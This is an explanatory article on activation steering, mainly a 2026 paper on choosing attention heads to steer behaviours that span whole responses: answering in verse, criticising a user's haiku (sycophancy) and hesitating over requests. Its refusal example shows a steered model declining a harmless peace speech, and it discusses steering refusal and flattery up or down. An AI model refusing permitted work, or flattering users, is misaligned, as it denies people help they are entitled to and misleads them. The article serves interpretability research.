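# Where to intervene when steering behaviours that spread across a language model's whole response

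## What is a diffuse behaviour, and what is an intervention point?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Researchers have used it to change a model's topic and sentiment, to make it refuse more or less often, and to make its answers more truthful. Steering requires choosing both what change to make and where in the network to make it. Choosing where is hard when the target is a property of a whole response. A model that answers in verse, or that finds fault with a poem its user loves, does so over dozens or hundreds of words, and no single word marks the behaviour. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question of where to steer such behaviours, and three of its test cases serve as examples throughout.

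### How a transformer writes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the probability of its first token, times that of its second given the first, and so on to the end.

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts in the terms that steering research uses. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model). Each layer in a stack then computes an update from the vector and adds it back, so the vector at each token position is a running total of the original token's vector and the updates so far. This running total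 is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the latest position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The heads carry information from one token position to another. From the residual stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them short vectors. To update the current position, it compares the current query with the keys of this and all earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The mixture, mapped back to the width of the residual stream, is what the head adds. The MLP works on one position at a time. It is made up of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the residual stream and adds its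 own fixed vector multiplied by that number. In symbols, with x for the residual stream at one position and H heads in the layer:

x_mid = x + head₁ + head₂ + … + head_H

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

All of this is addition, so the final scores are a sum with one term for each head and each MLP. This makes it possible to change one component separately. The change still affects the rest of the network, because components interact only through the residual stream, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition.

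A language model computes the keys and values for each token once, stores them in the KV cache, and reuses them for each new token. If someone alters the residual stream at the last token of a prompt, halfway up the stack, the layers above will compute altered keys and values for that position. The cache will keep them, and the attention heads will draw on them for every token the model then writes, so one change at a prompt token can affect the whole response. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe the spread as vertical, through the later layers, and horizontal, into future tokens. They also warn that when steering repeats the change at each new token, small changes can compound until the text degrades.

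### The steering formula

The basic operation is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is an activation, the vector that some part of the network produces at some token position. The steering vector v points towards the behaviour, the number α sets the steering strength, and h′ is what the rest of the network receives in place of h. Methods commonly add αv to h, but some overwrite h with a scaled average activation.

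The usual recipe for v is the difference in means. It starts from contrastive pairs: near-identical prompts, one of which elicits the behaviour while the other does not. The researcher runs both, records the activation at the same place each time, and subtracts the average without the behaviour from the average with it. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With two dimensions and invented numbers, a vector for verse could come out like this:

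| Question | Activation with "Respond in verse" | Activation with "Respond in prose" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is truth? | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| What is time? | (6, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| What is home? | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Average | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is v = (3, 1). The first coordinate changes by 3 in every pair, so it seems to represent verse. The second changes by −1, 3 and 1, so it seems to reflect differences between the individual questions. Averaging over three pairs has only partly removed these differences, and averaging over hundreds would remove more.

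A new question under the prose instruction has activation h = (2, 0). At α = 1, steering gives (5, 1), close to the average for verse. At α = 2, it gives (8, 2). This first coordinate is larger than any in the table, so the later layers receive an input unlike those that produced the vector. At α = −1, steering gives (−1, −1), which moves the activation away from verse.

Too large an α spoils the text, and a result in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) may help explain why. The paper proves, in a simplified model of steering, that as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones. This suggests there is a middle range of α where related tokens are more probable than unrelated ones, before the model collapses onto a handful of words.

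The value of α means little outside its own experiment. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) steered one model towards refusal with α = 100 and another with α = 2.5, choosing each value by its effect on behaviour.

### Behaviours that no single token reveals

Some behaviours can be detected from a particular token. If a question offers options A and B, and A is the flattering answer, then the probability of the token "A" straight after the question measures flattery, and computing it takes a single run of the model. Topics are nearly as easy to detect, since a model writing about weddings will soon use the word "wedding" or "bride".

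A diffuse behaviour is a property of a response that shows across many tokens and that a reader cannot read off any one of them. The three running examples come from contrastive pairs in which the prompts differ at one token position and the responses differ nearly everywhere:

| Behaviour | Prompt without it | Prompt with it | What a judge model has to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in verse | "Respond in prose", then a question | "Respond in verse", then the same question | Whether the response is in verse |
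| Criticising a poem | A haiku the user claims to love | The same haiku, which the user claims to hate | Whether the steered response finds more flaws than the unsteered one |
| Hesitating over a request | Instructions to plant a flower | Instructions to plant a bomb | Whether the steered response shows more hesitation than the unsteered one |

In each case, steering should produce the behaviour on the prompt that would not normally elicit it. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues include a sample of each behaviour. Given the prompt "What is sorrow?", the unsteered model gives a dictionary-like definition and the steered one gives four short lines about shadows, rain and heartache. Any of those words could appear in a prose paragraph, so it is the length and arrangement of the lines that make the answer verse.

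The second sample tests for sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The user shares a haiku about spring rain, a doctor and lilacs, and says they love it. Without steering, the model responds with five numbered points of praise. With steering, it gives three numbered criticisms and a rewritten haiku. The critical response still calls one line "a lovely sentiment", and both responses have the same numbered layout and courteous tone, so counting kind words would be a poor way to tell them apart.

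The harmless request is for a public speech promoting peace. The unsteered model writes the speech, while the steered model apologises and declines, giving the reason that such a speech might seem to glorify violence.

Hesitation is the least diffuse of the three, because a refusal can often be recognised from its opening words, which is why many studies have detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". This method can wrongly count a response that apologises and then does what the user wanted. It can also miss refusals that use none of the listed phrases, such as those that ask for missing context or change the subject. Joad and colleagues found that steering along different refusal-related vectors produces such differences in style.

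How often this happens depends on the material. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), which put yes-or-no decisions to language models, reports that phrase matching raised many false alarms on "soft refusals", responses that begin with a complaint but then comply. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a phrase detector agreed with the majority of human annotators 80% of the time and counted more refusals than they did. Joad and colleagues instead labelled responses with WildGuard, a trained refusal classifier, and validated the labels by hand. A phrase list is therefore a rough but usable way to detect plain refusals. It is least reliable on responses that waver, which are the ones at issue here, and nobody has a comparable list for verse or criticism.

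The alternative in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' experiments is to use a second language model as a judge. It reads the entire response and answers the question in the table's last column on a five-point scale, and only the top rating counts as success. Its verdicts matched those of a single human annotator in 95.5% of cases for verse, 84.0% for hesitation and 82.4% for criticism. The hesitation figure is only slightly above the 80% that the phrase detector reached in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, and the two come from different data and different questions, so the main reason to use a judge is that it can assess things no list of phrases covers. Given the question this judge answers, a steered response that hesitates at length and then complies can still count as a success, and the researchers acknowledge that several of their steered responses did hesitate before answering.

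Choosing where to intervene means trying many places and scoring each. If a telltale token marks the behaviour, each score takes one run of the model. If the behaviour is diffuse, the researcher must either generate and judge a full response for every candidate place, which is slow, or find a score that covers the whole response without generating it again. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' method, generative causal mediation, takes the second approach by measuring how much a component shifts the probability of responses already written.

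### Where to steer, and how

An intervention point is the place where steering acts. Specifying one takes three choices, which together determine which h the formula changes.

One choice is which component to steer: the residual stream as a whole, the output of an attention head, or a neuron in an MLP. The residual stream at a given layer holds the sum of everything the network has computed so far at that position, so steering it is less selective than steering a head's output, which is only one term in the sum. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues prefer heads for diffuse behaviours because heads pass information between tokens, which is a reasonable motive but not in itself evidence that heads work better.

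An intervention point also has a layer. A change made in an early layer can spread through the most later computation, but the relevant distinction, such as praise versus criticism, may not yet exist there in usable form. A model with 40 layers of 40 heads has 1,600 candidate heads, and there are far too many ways to choose 80 of them to search. Researchers therefore rank the heads individually and take the top of the list.

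The remaining choice is which token positions to steer. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four options from earlier work: every token of the prompt, only the last token of the prompt, every token the model writes, or all of these. A researcher can also choose at random whether to steer each position, as *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does with an on/off switch in the formula.

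"How" covers the rest, namely the vector v and the strength α. It includes where the researcher reads the vector, which can differ from where steering adds it. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the method of adding the vector fixed and varied only the text and token positions that supplied it. When they read the activation at the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, steering succeeded 47.6% of the time, averaged over three models and four families of task. When they averaged activations over answers that displayed the behaviour, it succeeded 19.8% of the time. Both figures use the best layers and strength they found in a search.

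If two studies built their vectors differently, a gap of that size could easily be mistaken for a difference between places. A fair comparison of places requires building the vector the same way each time. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues do this by pairing each of five ways of choosing heads with each of three ways of steering them.

Strength is harder to hold constant across places, because the same α can have a different effect in each. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* used factors of up to 50 on a Gemma model when steering only the last prompt token, up to 5 when steering every prompt token, and up to 3 when steering all tokens. Comparing these places at a single α would have favoured whichever one suited that value, so it is better to tune α separately for each place and compare the best results.

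### How the first methods chose their places

The methods that made steering popular date from 2023, and their developers mostly chose where to intervene using signals much narrower than a whole response. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between the activations on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the residual stream. They steered GPT-2 XL towards weddings at each layer in turn and counted wedding-related words. Layer 6 worked best, with over 90% of completions on topic against about 2% without steering. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in the final answer letter, "A" or "B", and read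 the activations at that letter. They chose the layer by its effect on 50 further multiple-choice questions, which was strongest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and tested free-form answers afterwards. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered towards truthfulness at individual attention heads, which they ranked by how well a simple classifier could tell true from false answers using the head's output at the answer's last token. Their method is a partial exception because they chose the number of heads, 48, and the steering strength, 15, using several scores, including a judge's ratings of answers the model had generated.

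Recent papers still rely on single tokens to find intervention points. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) chooses its layer and strength using the gap between the next-token scores of the correct option and the wrong option that the user suggested. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses single target tokens to forecast good places to intervene. A demonstration on refusal gave encouraging early results, and the paper names systematic tests on longer targets as the main task for future work.

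A narrow signal may still lead to the right place to intervene. Panickssery and colleagues shifted free-form answers in the intended direction for all seven behaviours they tried, according to GPT-4's ratings. But in one case the multiple-choice signal was a poor guide. In their 13-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector at layer 13 lowered the average probability of the sycophantic option from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it also lowered the probability, to 0.56. Someone relying on those numbers alone would have concluded that the vector hardly worked there. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave to future work whether the best places to intervene are the same for single-token behaviours and long responses.

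## How can a component be scored against a whole response?

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' method, generative causal mediation (GCM), scores each attention head against a pair of recorded responses, one with the behaviour and one without. *Weight Patching* (2026), which deals with behaviours such as instruction following, gives another reason to look beyond single tokens: one token is often not enough to tell whether a model has taken up an instruction and is keeping to it.

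### The procedure

GCM builds on activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another to see what changes. For verse, the steps are:

1. Write contrastive pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?"
2. Let the model answer both prompts, and record the prose response and the verse response.
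3. Run the model on the verse prompt and save the output of every attention head at every token.
4. Run the model on the prose prompt, but at one head, Z, swap in the output saved from the verse prompt. The layers above recompute as usual.
5. Measure the log-probability that this patched model gives to each recorded response, and subtract the prose figure from the verse figure.
6. Repeat for every head and every pair, average each head's scores over the pairs, and rank the heads.

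In symbols, with natural logarithms throughout:

IE(Z) = log P(verse response | prose prompt, Z patched) − log P(prose response | prose prompt, Z patched)

IE stands for indirect effect, the part of a prompt's effect on the output that passes through a given component. Changing "prose" to "verse" in the prompt can affect every head that reads the changed word, directly or through other heads, but patching lets the change through at only one head.

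The one-word difference keeps the two prompts aligned, so each activation on the prose prompt has a counterpart on the verse prompt. The patch makes a difference only from the changed word on. A head reads only the current and earlier tokens, so its output before that word is the same in both runs.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues built 50 pairs for each behaviour. They took haiku from a poetry website, asked GPT-4o for questions that have no objective answer and need only about 30 words to answer, and wrote the refusal pairs by hand. The model always picked the most probable next token, so its responses were repeatable. A judge model checked that each pair had one response with the behaviour and one without it.

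In the haiku pairs, the changed word is always "love" or "hate", and in the verse pairs it is always "prose" or "verse". A head that passes on the word "hate" regardless of context could therefore score well on criticism. This is less likely with the refusal pairs, because each has its own changed word ("flower" and "bomb" in one of them). To score well across all 50, a head has to pass on something that the harmful words share.

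The formula does not subtract the score of the unpatched model, so a head with no effect does not score zero. Suppose that, on the prose prompt, the unpatched model gives the verse response a log-probability of −250 and the prose response −50. The difference is −200, which is also the score of any head with no effect. If patching head Z changes the two log-probabilities to −248 and −50.5, the score is −197.5, so the patch has raised it by 2.5. The unpatched score is the same for all heads within a pair, so leaving it in does not change their ranking, but it does make the sign of a raw score meaningless.

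### The cost of asking a judge instead

A researcher could also patch a head, have the model generate a new response, and use a judge model to classify whether it is in verse. Testing 1,600 heads on 50 pairs this way would require 80,000 responses. At 128 tokens each, the model would have to generate about ten million tokens, one at a time. The judge, which has 70 billion parameters in these experiments, would then have to process all 80,000 responses.

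GCM also needs 80,000 patched runs, but none of them generates text. Each run takes the prompt and a recorded response as one input and gives the probability of every token in the response. This is teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes as one forward pass over the query and a fixed answer. The researcher needs the judge only to check the recorded responses at the start and to assess the steered ones at the end.

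Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues' *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, the workshop paper that preceded GCM, points out that, besides its cost, a judge has the drawback of giving only coarse feedback. Changing one head out of 1,600 will rarely turn a prose answer into a poem, so a judge with a five-point scale would probably give most heads the lowest score. A difference in log-probability can register a shift far too small to change the text, so it can rank heads that would otherwise tie.

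### Adding up the tokens

A response's probability is a product with one factor for each token, so its log-probability is a sum:

log P(response) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token n | all earlier tokens)

Every term also depends on the prompt and on the patch. A head can therefore earn a high score through a large effect on one token or through small effects on many. Take two invented heads and a verse response of 128 tokens, and assume that neither head changes the probability of the prose response:

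| Gain in log-probability | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Each of the other 127 tokens | 0 | 0.02 |
| Whole response | 2.0 | 2.56 |

Patching head A makes the first token about 7.4 times as probable, while patching head B makes it only 2% more probable. A researcher who tested only the first token would rank A far above B and might dismiss B as noise. But patching B has the larger effect on the whole response, making it about 13 times as probable, compared with 7.4 times for A.

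The reversal depends on how many tokens the researcher records. B overtakes A only after 100 tokens, so at 64 tokens A would still lead by 2.0 to 1.28. A high total also doesn't show that a head's effect is spread out, since a head that added 3.0 to the first token and nothing elsewhere would beat them both. The researcher would have to look at the separate terms to see whether the effect is spread out.

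The choice of metric can thus change which components look important. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) notes that searches for the parts of a model responsible for a task can be highly sensitive to the metric. Sun used a next-token metric to study two-number addition, where it is easier to justify than it would be for a poem.

### Estimating every head at once

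Even without generation, 80,000 patched runs are expensive. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from calculus. Let f(z) be the log-probability of the verse response minus that of the prose response, treated as a function of one head's output z on the prose prompt. Normally that output is z_orig, and the patch changes it to z_contrast. If f is close to a straight line between the two values, then

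f(z_contrast) ≈ f(z_orig) + ∇f(z_orig) · (z_contrast − z_orig)

where ∇f, the gradient, gives the rate at which f changes as each number in z changes. Moving f(z_orig) to the left-hand side leaves the estimated effect of the patch:

estimated IE(Z) = ∇f(z_orig) · (z_contrast − z_orig)

A backward pass, the computation used in training, gives the gradient for all heads at once. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, apparently treating the two recorded responses as one batch. Fifty pairs therefore take 150 passes, however many heads the model has.

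Version 1 of their paper (February 2026) prints the difference as z_orig − z_contrast, which reverses the sign. Suppose that a head's output is a single number, 1 on the prose prompt and 3 on the verse prompt, and that f rises by 0.5 for each unit. Patching should raise f by about 0.5 × 2 = 1, but the printed formula gives −1. Ranking heads from highest to lowest by this formula would put those that most favour verse at the bottom. The formula is probably a misprint, because heads chosen by the gradient estimate steered about as well as heads chosen by full patching, which would be hard to explain if the ranking had been reversed. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define the change in the opposite order to the printed formula, as the new activation minus the old one.

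The straight-line assumption can fail badly for individual heads. Zhang and Wang compared the gradient estimate with full patching in fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and little to the patched component itself. On a task where GPT-2 has to work out which of two named people received something, the gradient estimate understated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4, so it ranked the head 27th, while full patching ranked it 7th.

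Such misses are the main risk when drawing up a shortlist. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had already found two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components. A shortlist can still be useful despite a few misses, though. On the same GPT-2 task, the estimate recovered 95% of the 20 heads that full patching ranked highest. A researcher could therefore use the gradient to pick, say, the top 40 heads and run full patching only on those, which would have included the head in 27th place.

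The estimate itself can also be improved. Zhang and Wang add a term for the curvature of f, which requires an extra backward pass. This cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6% on one task, but on another, where the patch changed the activations a great deal, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses patterns in the errors to correct them. In its GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component tended to be wrong in the same direction on every prompt. Averaging scores over prompts, as GCM does, does not remove such errors. Measuring the errors on some prompts and correcting for them on others cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on a factual task. According to the paper's projections, however, the correction saves computation overall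 only over a few thousand prompts, so a researcher with 50 pairs would do better to patch the shortlist directly.

All these error figures come from scores based on one or two candidate next tokens. The score for a whole response sums many such terms, and their errors could cancel or accumulate. The best available evidence for long responses is indirect. In GCM's own experiments, full patching and the gradient estimate led to similar steering results.

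### Switching heads off

GCM's third variant, the head knockout, needs no activations from the verse prompt. The researcher sets a head's output to zero on the prose prompt and again compares the two recorded responses:

IE₀(Z) = log P(verse response | prose prompt, Z = 0) − log P(prose response | prose prompt, Z = 0)

A high knockout score marks a head whose normal output keeps the model writing prose, but steering needs a head that can make the model write verse when its output changes. Such a head may contribute nothing on a prose prompt, so switching it off changes nothing and it gets no credit. A knockout also sets the head's output to zero, which may be far from any output it normally produces, so it can disturb the text in ways unrelated to verse. These problems may explain why, across all the experiments, heads chosen by knockout steered no better than heads chosen at random.

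### What recorded text leaves out

Teacher forcing saves computation, but it also makes later parts of a response much easier for the model to predict. To score the verse response, the researcher feeds in its first line before measuring the probability of the second. Even with the prose instruction in the prompt, that first line may well make another line of verse more probable.

This limits how much a patch can raise the score on later tokens. A patch can add at most −log p to the score for a token with probability p. If the first word of the poem has a probability of 0.001 on the prose prompt, raising it to 0.01 adds 2.3, and raising it further would add more. If the sixtieth word already has a probability of 0.8, the most a patch can add is 0.22. Although the score sums over the whole response, much of the difference between heads may come from its opening. *The pitfalls of next-token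 prediction* describes an extreme case from training.

In that 2024 paper's task, several paths lead from a start point, and the model must write out the one that reaches a given goal. Choosing the first step is hard. Once the correct first step is in the input, the model can find each remaining step by looking up what connects to the previous one, without considering the goal.

Gains on later tokens are also hard to interpret. Suppose a model that has written one line of verse continues in verse 99 times out of 100, with or without the patch. Head B's small gains on the later tokens must then come mostly from favouring this poem's words over those of other poems, rather than from making verse more likely. Conversely, a head might make the model write a quite different poem and get a low score because the recorded poem became no more likely. Averaging over 50 pairs should reduce both effects,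 though it will not remove a general tendency to favour words that are common in poems.

Research on model editing, which changes a model's weights to alter its knowledge or behaviour, shows that teacher forcing can mislead. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method it tested did worse when the model generated its own answer, and that the weaker methods lost the most. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports an edit for reading Arabic handwriting, made to a small model that handles images and text. The edit helped under teacher forcing but did slight harm in generation, a loss of 0.012. Checking the edit on the edited model's own outputs was a partial remedy.

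Misleading teacher-forced scores are less of a problem for GCM than for these studies, because GCM uses teacher forcing only to choose the heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues measured success on text that the steered model had generated freely, so a misleading score would make them miss good heads but would not inflate their results. The remedy from *Edits Without Abilities* would also suit GCM, because generating and judging responses is practical for a few dozen top-scoring heads even if it is not for 1,600.

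### Responses of different lengths

Each token's log-probability is zero or less, so a longer response nearly always has a lower total. This alone does not affect the ranking of heads, because every head is scored on the same pair of responses. But length can distort the ranking when a patch damages the model. If a patch lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01, whatever the style, a prose response of 128 tokens loses 1.28 and a verse response of 30 tokens loses 0.30. The difference between the two totals shifts by 0.98 in favour of verse, so the head looks useful even though the patch has only made the model slightly worse at everything.

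An effect can also build up over more terms in a long response, so pairs with long responses count for more in the average. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say their recorded responses are 128 tokens long, which would keep both problems small, but their sample prose answer to "What is sorrow?" has only 31 words.

Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens removes the false gain in this example, since both responses then lose 0.01. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) average the token probabilities themselves rather than their logarithms, and compare the ratio between two continuations' means with and without the patch. Their measure is less tied to length, and it equals zero when a patch does nothing. However, likely tokens dominate it. A rise from 0.80 to 0.82 adds more than twice as much to the mean as a rise from 0.001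 to 0.01, even though the second makes a token ten times as probable. For verse, where the unlikely opening words may matter most, an average of log-probabilities seems the better choice.

### Scoring heads singly and steering them together

GCM scores one head at a time and then steers the top few per cent all at once. This works best if the heads' effects add up. Suppose heads C and D each raise the score by 1.0 alone but only by 1.1 together, because they pass on the same information. Head E raises it by 0.6 alone and by 1.6 together with C. Choosing the two heads with the highest individual scores gives C and D, although C and E would do better. The gradient estimate omits a cross term for each pair of heads. Zhang and Wang note that these terms affect the combined result but not the individual scores, so a more accurate estimate for each head would still omit them.

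Yan and colleagues measured how far the combined effect of two attention heads differs from the sum of their separate effects. They patched the 36 heads in three layers of GPT-2 small two at a time, then subtracted the sum of each pair's separate effects from the pair's joint effect. Some pairs had a larger effect together than that sum, and others had a smaller one.

They then compared four ways of choosing a set of heads. Top-k selection, which GCM also uses, scores each head alone and takes the highest-scoring ones. Greedy selection repeatedly adds the head that helps most alongside those already in the set. Random selection tries 1,000 sets and keeps the best one. Their own method gives every head a dial between 0, its normal output, and 1, its output from the contrasting prompt, and adjusts all the dials at once by gradient descent. Two penalties, which grow during the search, push most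 dials down to 0 and discourage values in between. The search stops when few enough dials remain above 0.5.

The tests concerned gender bias. In one example, the prompt is "The technician told the customer that she", the contrasting prompt ends in "he", and the two continuations are "could pay with cash" and "had completed the repair". WinoGender and WinoBias are two collections of such sentences. The score is the proportional change in the ratio between the continuations' probabilities, so a score of 0.2 means the ratio changed by 20%.

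| Model and dataset | Top-k, 10% of heads | Joint search, 10% | Top-k, 40% of heads | Joint search, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 0.191 | 0.203 | 0.205 | 0.233 |
| GPT-2 XL, WinoGender | 0.155 | 0.159 | 0.188 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WinoGender | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoGender | 0.450 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 2.449 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoBias | 0.279 | 0.752 | 0.415 | 2.747 |

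In the GPT-2 and Qwen models, choosing heads jointly improved scores by only 2% to 6% at 10% of heads, and by somewhat more at 40%. Since GCM is meant to steer a tenth of the heads or fewer, these results suggest that scoring heads individually works nearly as well for its purposes. The Llama results show that this isn't reliable. On WinoBias, the joint search scored well over twice as high as top-k even at 10%. On WinoGender, top-k scored higher at 10%, the only such case among the attention-head results, but its score fell as it added more heads, so some heads that looked useful alone must have interfered with the others.

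Two methods can also score similarly while selecting different heads. In GPT-2 small on WinoBias, with 20% of heads, top-k scored 0.111 and the joint search 0.115. The two sets of heads had a Jaccard index of 0.44, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number that appear in either set. If the sets were the same size, they shared only about three in five of their heads. A head's absence from GCM's list is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part in the behaviour.

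Where Yan and colleagues could feasibly run greedy selection, it usually did slightly better than the joint search, but the computation it needs rises steeply. Choosing 80 heads out of 1,600 takes 1,600 patched runs over the data with top-k and 124,760 with greedy selection. On GPT-2 medium and WinoGender, greedy selection took almost six hours, top-k under three minutes and the joint search about a minute and a half.

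These results may not carry over directly to long responses. The continuations were a few words long, and the patches replaced the heads' attention weights, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier token, whereas GCM replaces the heads' outputs. But the joint search does not depend on either choice. It needs a score with a gradient, and GCM's difference in log-probability has one. A researcher could therefore use the search to choose heads for verse as a set, and compare the steered responses with those from the top-k list.

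## Can a few attention heads control a long response?

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested GCM's rankings of attention heads by steering the top heads and judging the model's responses. On the prompts used to rank the heads, steering fewer than a tenth of them usually produced the behaviour, but steering every head often produced it too. The experiment therefore shows that a few heads can be enough, but it is weaker evidence that choosing them is worth the effort.

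### The experiment

The researchers used three chat models of 10 to 14 billion parameters: SOLAR, OLMo 2 and Qwen1.5. For each model and each of the three behaviours, they picked heads in five ways. Three were the variants of GCM (activation patching, attribution patching and knockouts), one used probes, and one picked heads at random. They then steered the chosen heads with one of three kinds of vector:

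- Difference-in-means steering adds the difference in means, multiplied by α, to a head's output.
- Mean steering overwrites the head's output with α times its average on the prompts that elicit the behaviour.
- Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, learns a change to the head's output from examples of the desired responses.

The experiments steered 1% to 10% of the heads in one-point steps, as well as 50% and 100%, at whole-number strengths from 1 to 10. Three models, three behaviours, five ways of choosing heads, three kinds of vector, 12 fractions of heads and ten strengths make 16,200 settings. With 50 prompts per setting, the total is 810,000 responses.

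The probes are simple classifiers, one per head, as in Li and colleagues' *Inference-Time Intervention*. The researchers trained each one on four fifths of the texts to tell those with the behaviour from those without it, then ranked heads by the classifiers' accuracy on the remaining fifth. If 50 pairs supply 100 texts, that fifth is 20 texts, so accuracy can take only 21 values and a great many of the roughly 1,600 heads must tie. GCM's scores are much finer, so this comparison uses a fairly weak version of probing.

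The rankings, steering vectors and test prompts all came from the same 50 pairs, so good results may partly depend on those particular prompts. On other datasets, the success rate ranged from about 10% to 80%.

### What counts as success

Besides the top rating for the behaviour, a steered response needs a score of two out of two from the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, for both relevance to the prompt and fluency. These requirements matter because strong steering can produce text that is vaguely poetic but broken, or that strays from the question.

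With relevance and fluency included, the judge's verdicts matched the human annotator's 87% of the time on average. There was only one annotator, so we don't know how often two people would have disagreed. If the judge makes the same mistakes with every method of choosing heads, errors of this size matter less for comparing the methods than for interpreting any one success rate.

For refusal and criticism, the judge compares the steered response with the unsteered one, and any increase in hesitation or criticism counts as success. A model that still praises a haiku warmly could pass by adding a few suggestions.

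This comparison may also overstate the effect of steering. When the researchers steered a random 1% of heads with the difference in means at α = 1, a very slight push, the judge found more criticism in 22% of responses from Qwen, 28% from OLMo and 34% from SOLAR. The same push never succeeded for refusal or verse. A 30% success rate for criticism could therefore mean that steering did almost nothing.

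It is also unclear whether the criticism task measures sycophancy. The examples of criticism are the model's answers to users who say they hate the haiku, so the model may simply be agreeing with the user. Steering towards these answers might make the model respond as if the user had expressed dislike, while leaving it just as sycophantic. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call the task sycophancy reduction, but their diagram shows the user's opinion as the variable that steering changes. One way to check would be to steer the model and then show it a poem that the user hates. The model should praise the poem more than it would without steering if it has become less sycophantic, but not if it is only responding as if the user disliked the poem more.

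### Average results

The table shows average success over all 12 fractions and ten strengths. The last row is the paper's overall average, and each other row is the average of the paper's nine figures for one kind of vector.

| Vector | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockouts | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Mean steering | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
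| ReFT | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

These averages look low because they include many settings where the steering was too weak to matter or strong enough to wreck the text. They measure how wide a range of settings works, which is useful to someone who can't do much tuning, but they are a poor guide to how well steering works at its best.

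GCM's lead over probes comes almost entirely from difference-in-means steering. With the other two kinds of vector, activation patching and probes are only about 0.02 apart. Knockouts also did better than both probes and random choice with difference-in-means steering, but their overall average is lower, mainly because of mean steering.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that both patching variants beat both baselines with p < 0.001, using 3,240 matched pairs of settings for each comparison. This p-value overstates the certainty, because the pairs are far from independent. Neighbouring settings steer mostly the same heads on the same 50 prompts, and there are only nine combinations of model and behaviour. The result recurs across those nine, which is better evidence. With the difference in means, activation patching beat random choice in all nine and probes in eight. The exception was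 refusal in OLMo, where it scored 0.55 against 0.58 for probes.

Choosing heads by activation patching instead of at random helped most with verse. Averaged over the three models, again with the difference in means, it raised the score from 0.14 to 0.36 for verse, from 0.22 to 0.42 for refusal, and from 0.59 to 0.76 for criticism.

Probes outperformed activation patching most clearly with mean steering. For verse, probes scored 0.45 against 0.20 on Qwen and 0.33 against 0.13 on SOLAR. For criticism on SOLAR, they scored 0.61 against 0.46. The Qwen gap appeared at more than one setting. For example, with 9% of heads at α = 10, steering the heads chosen by probes produced verse every time, while steering those chosen by activation patching produced it 12% of the time.

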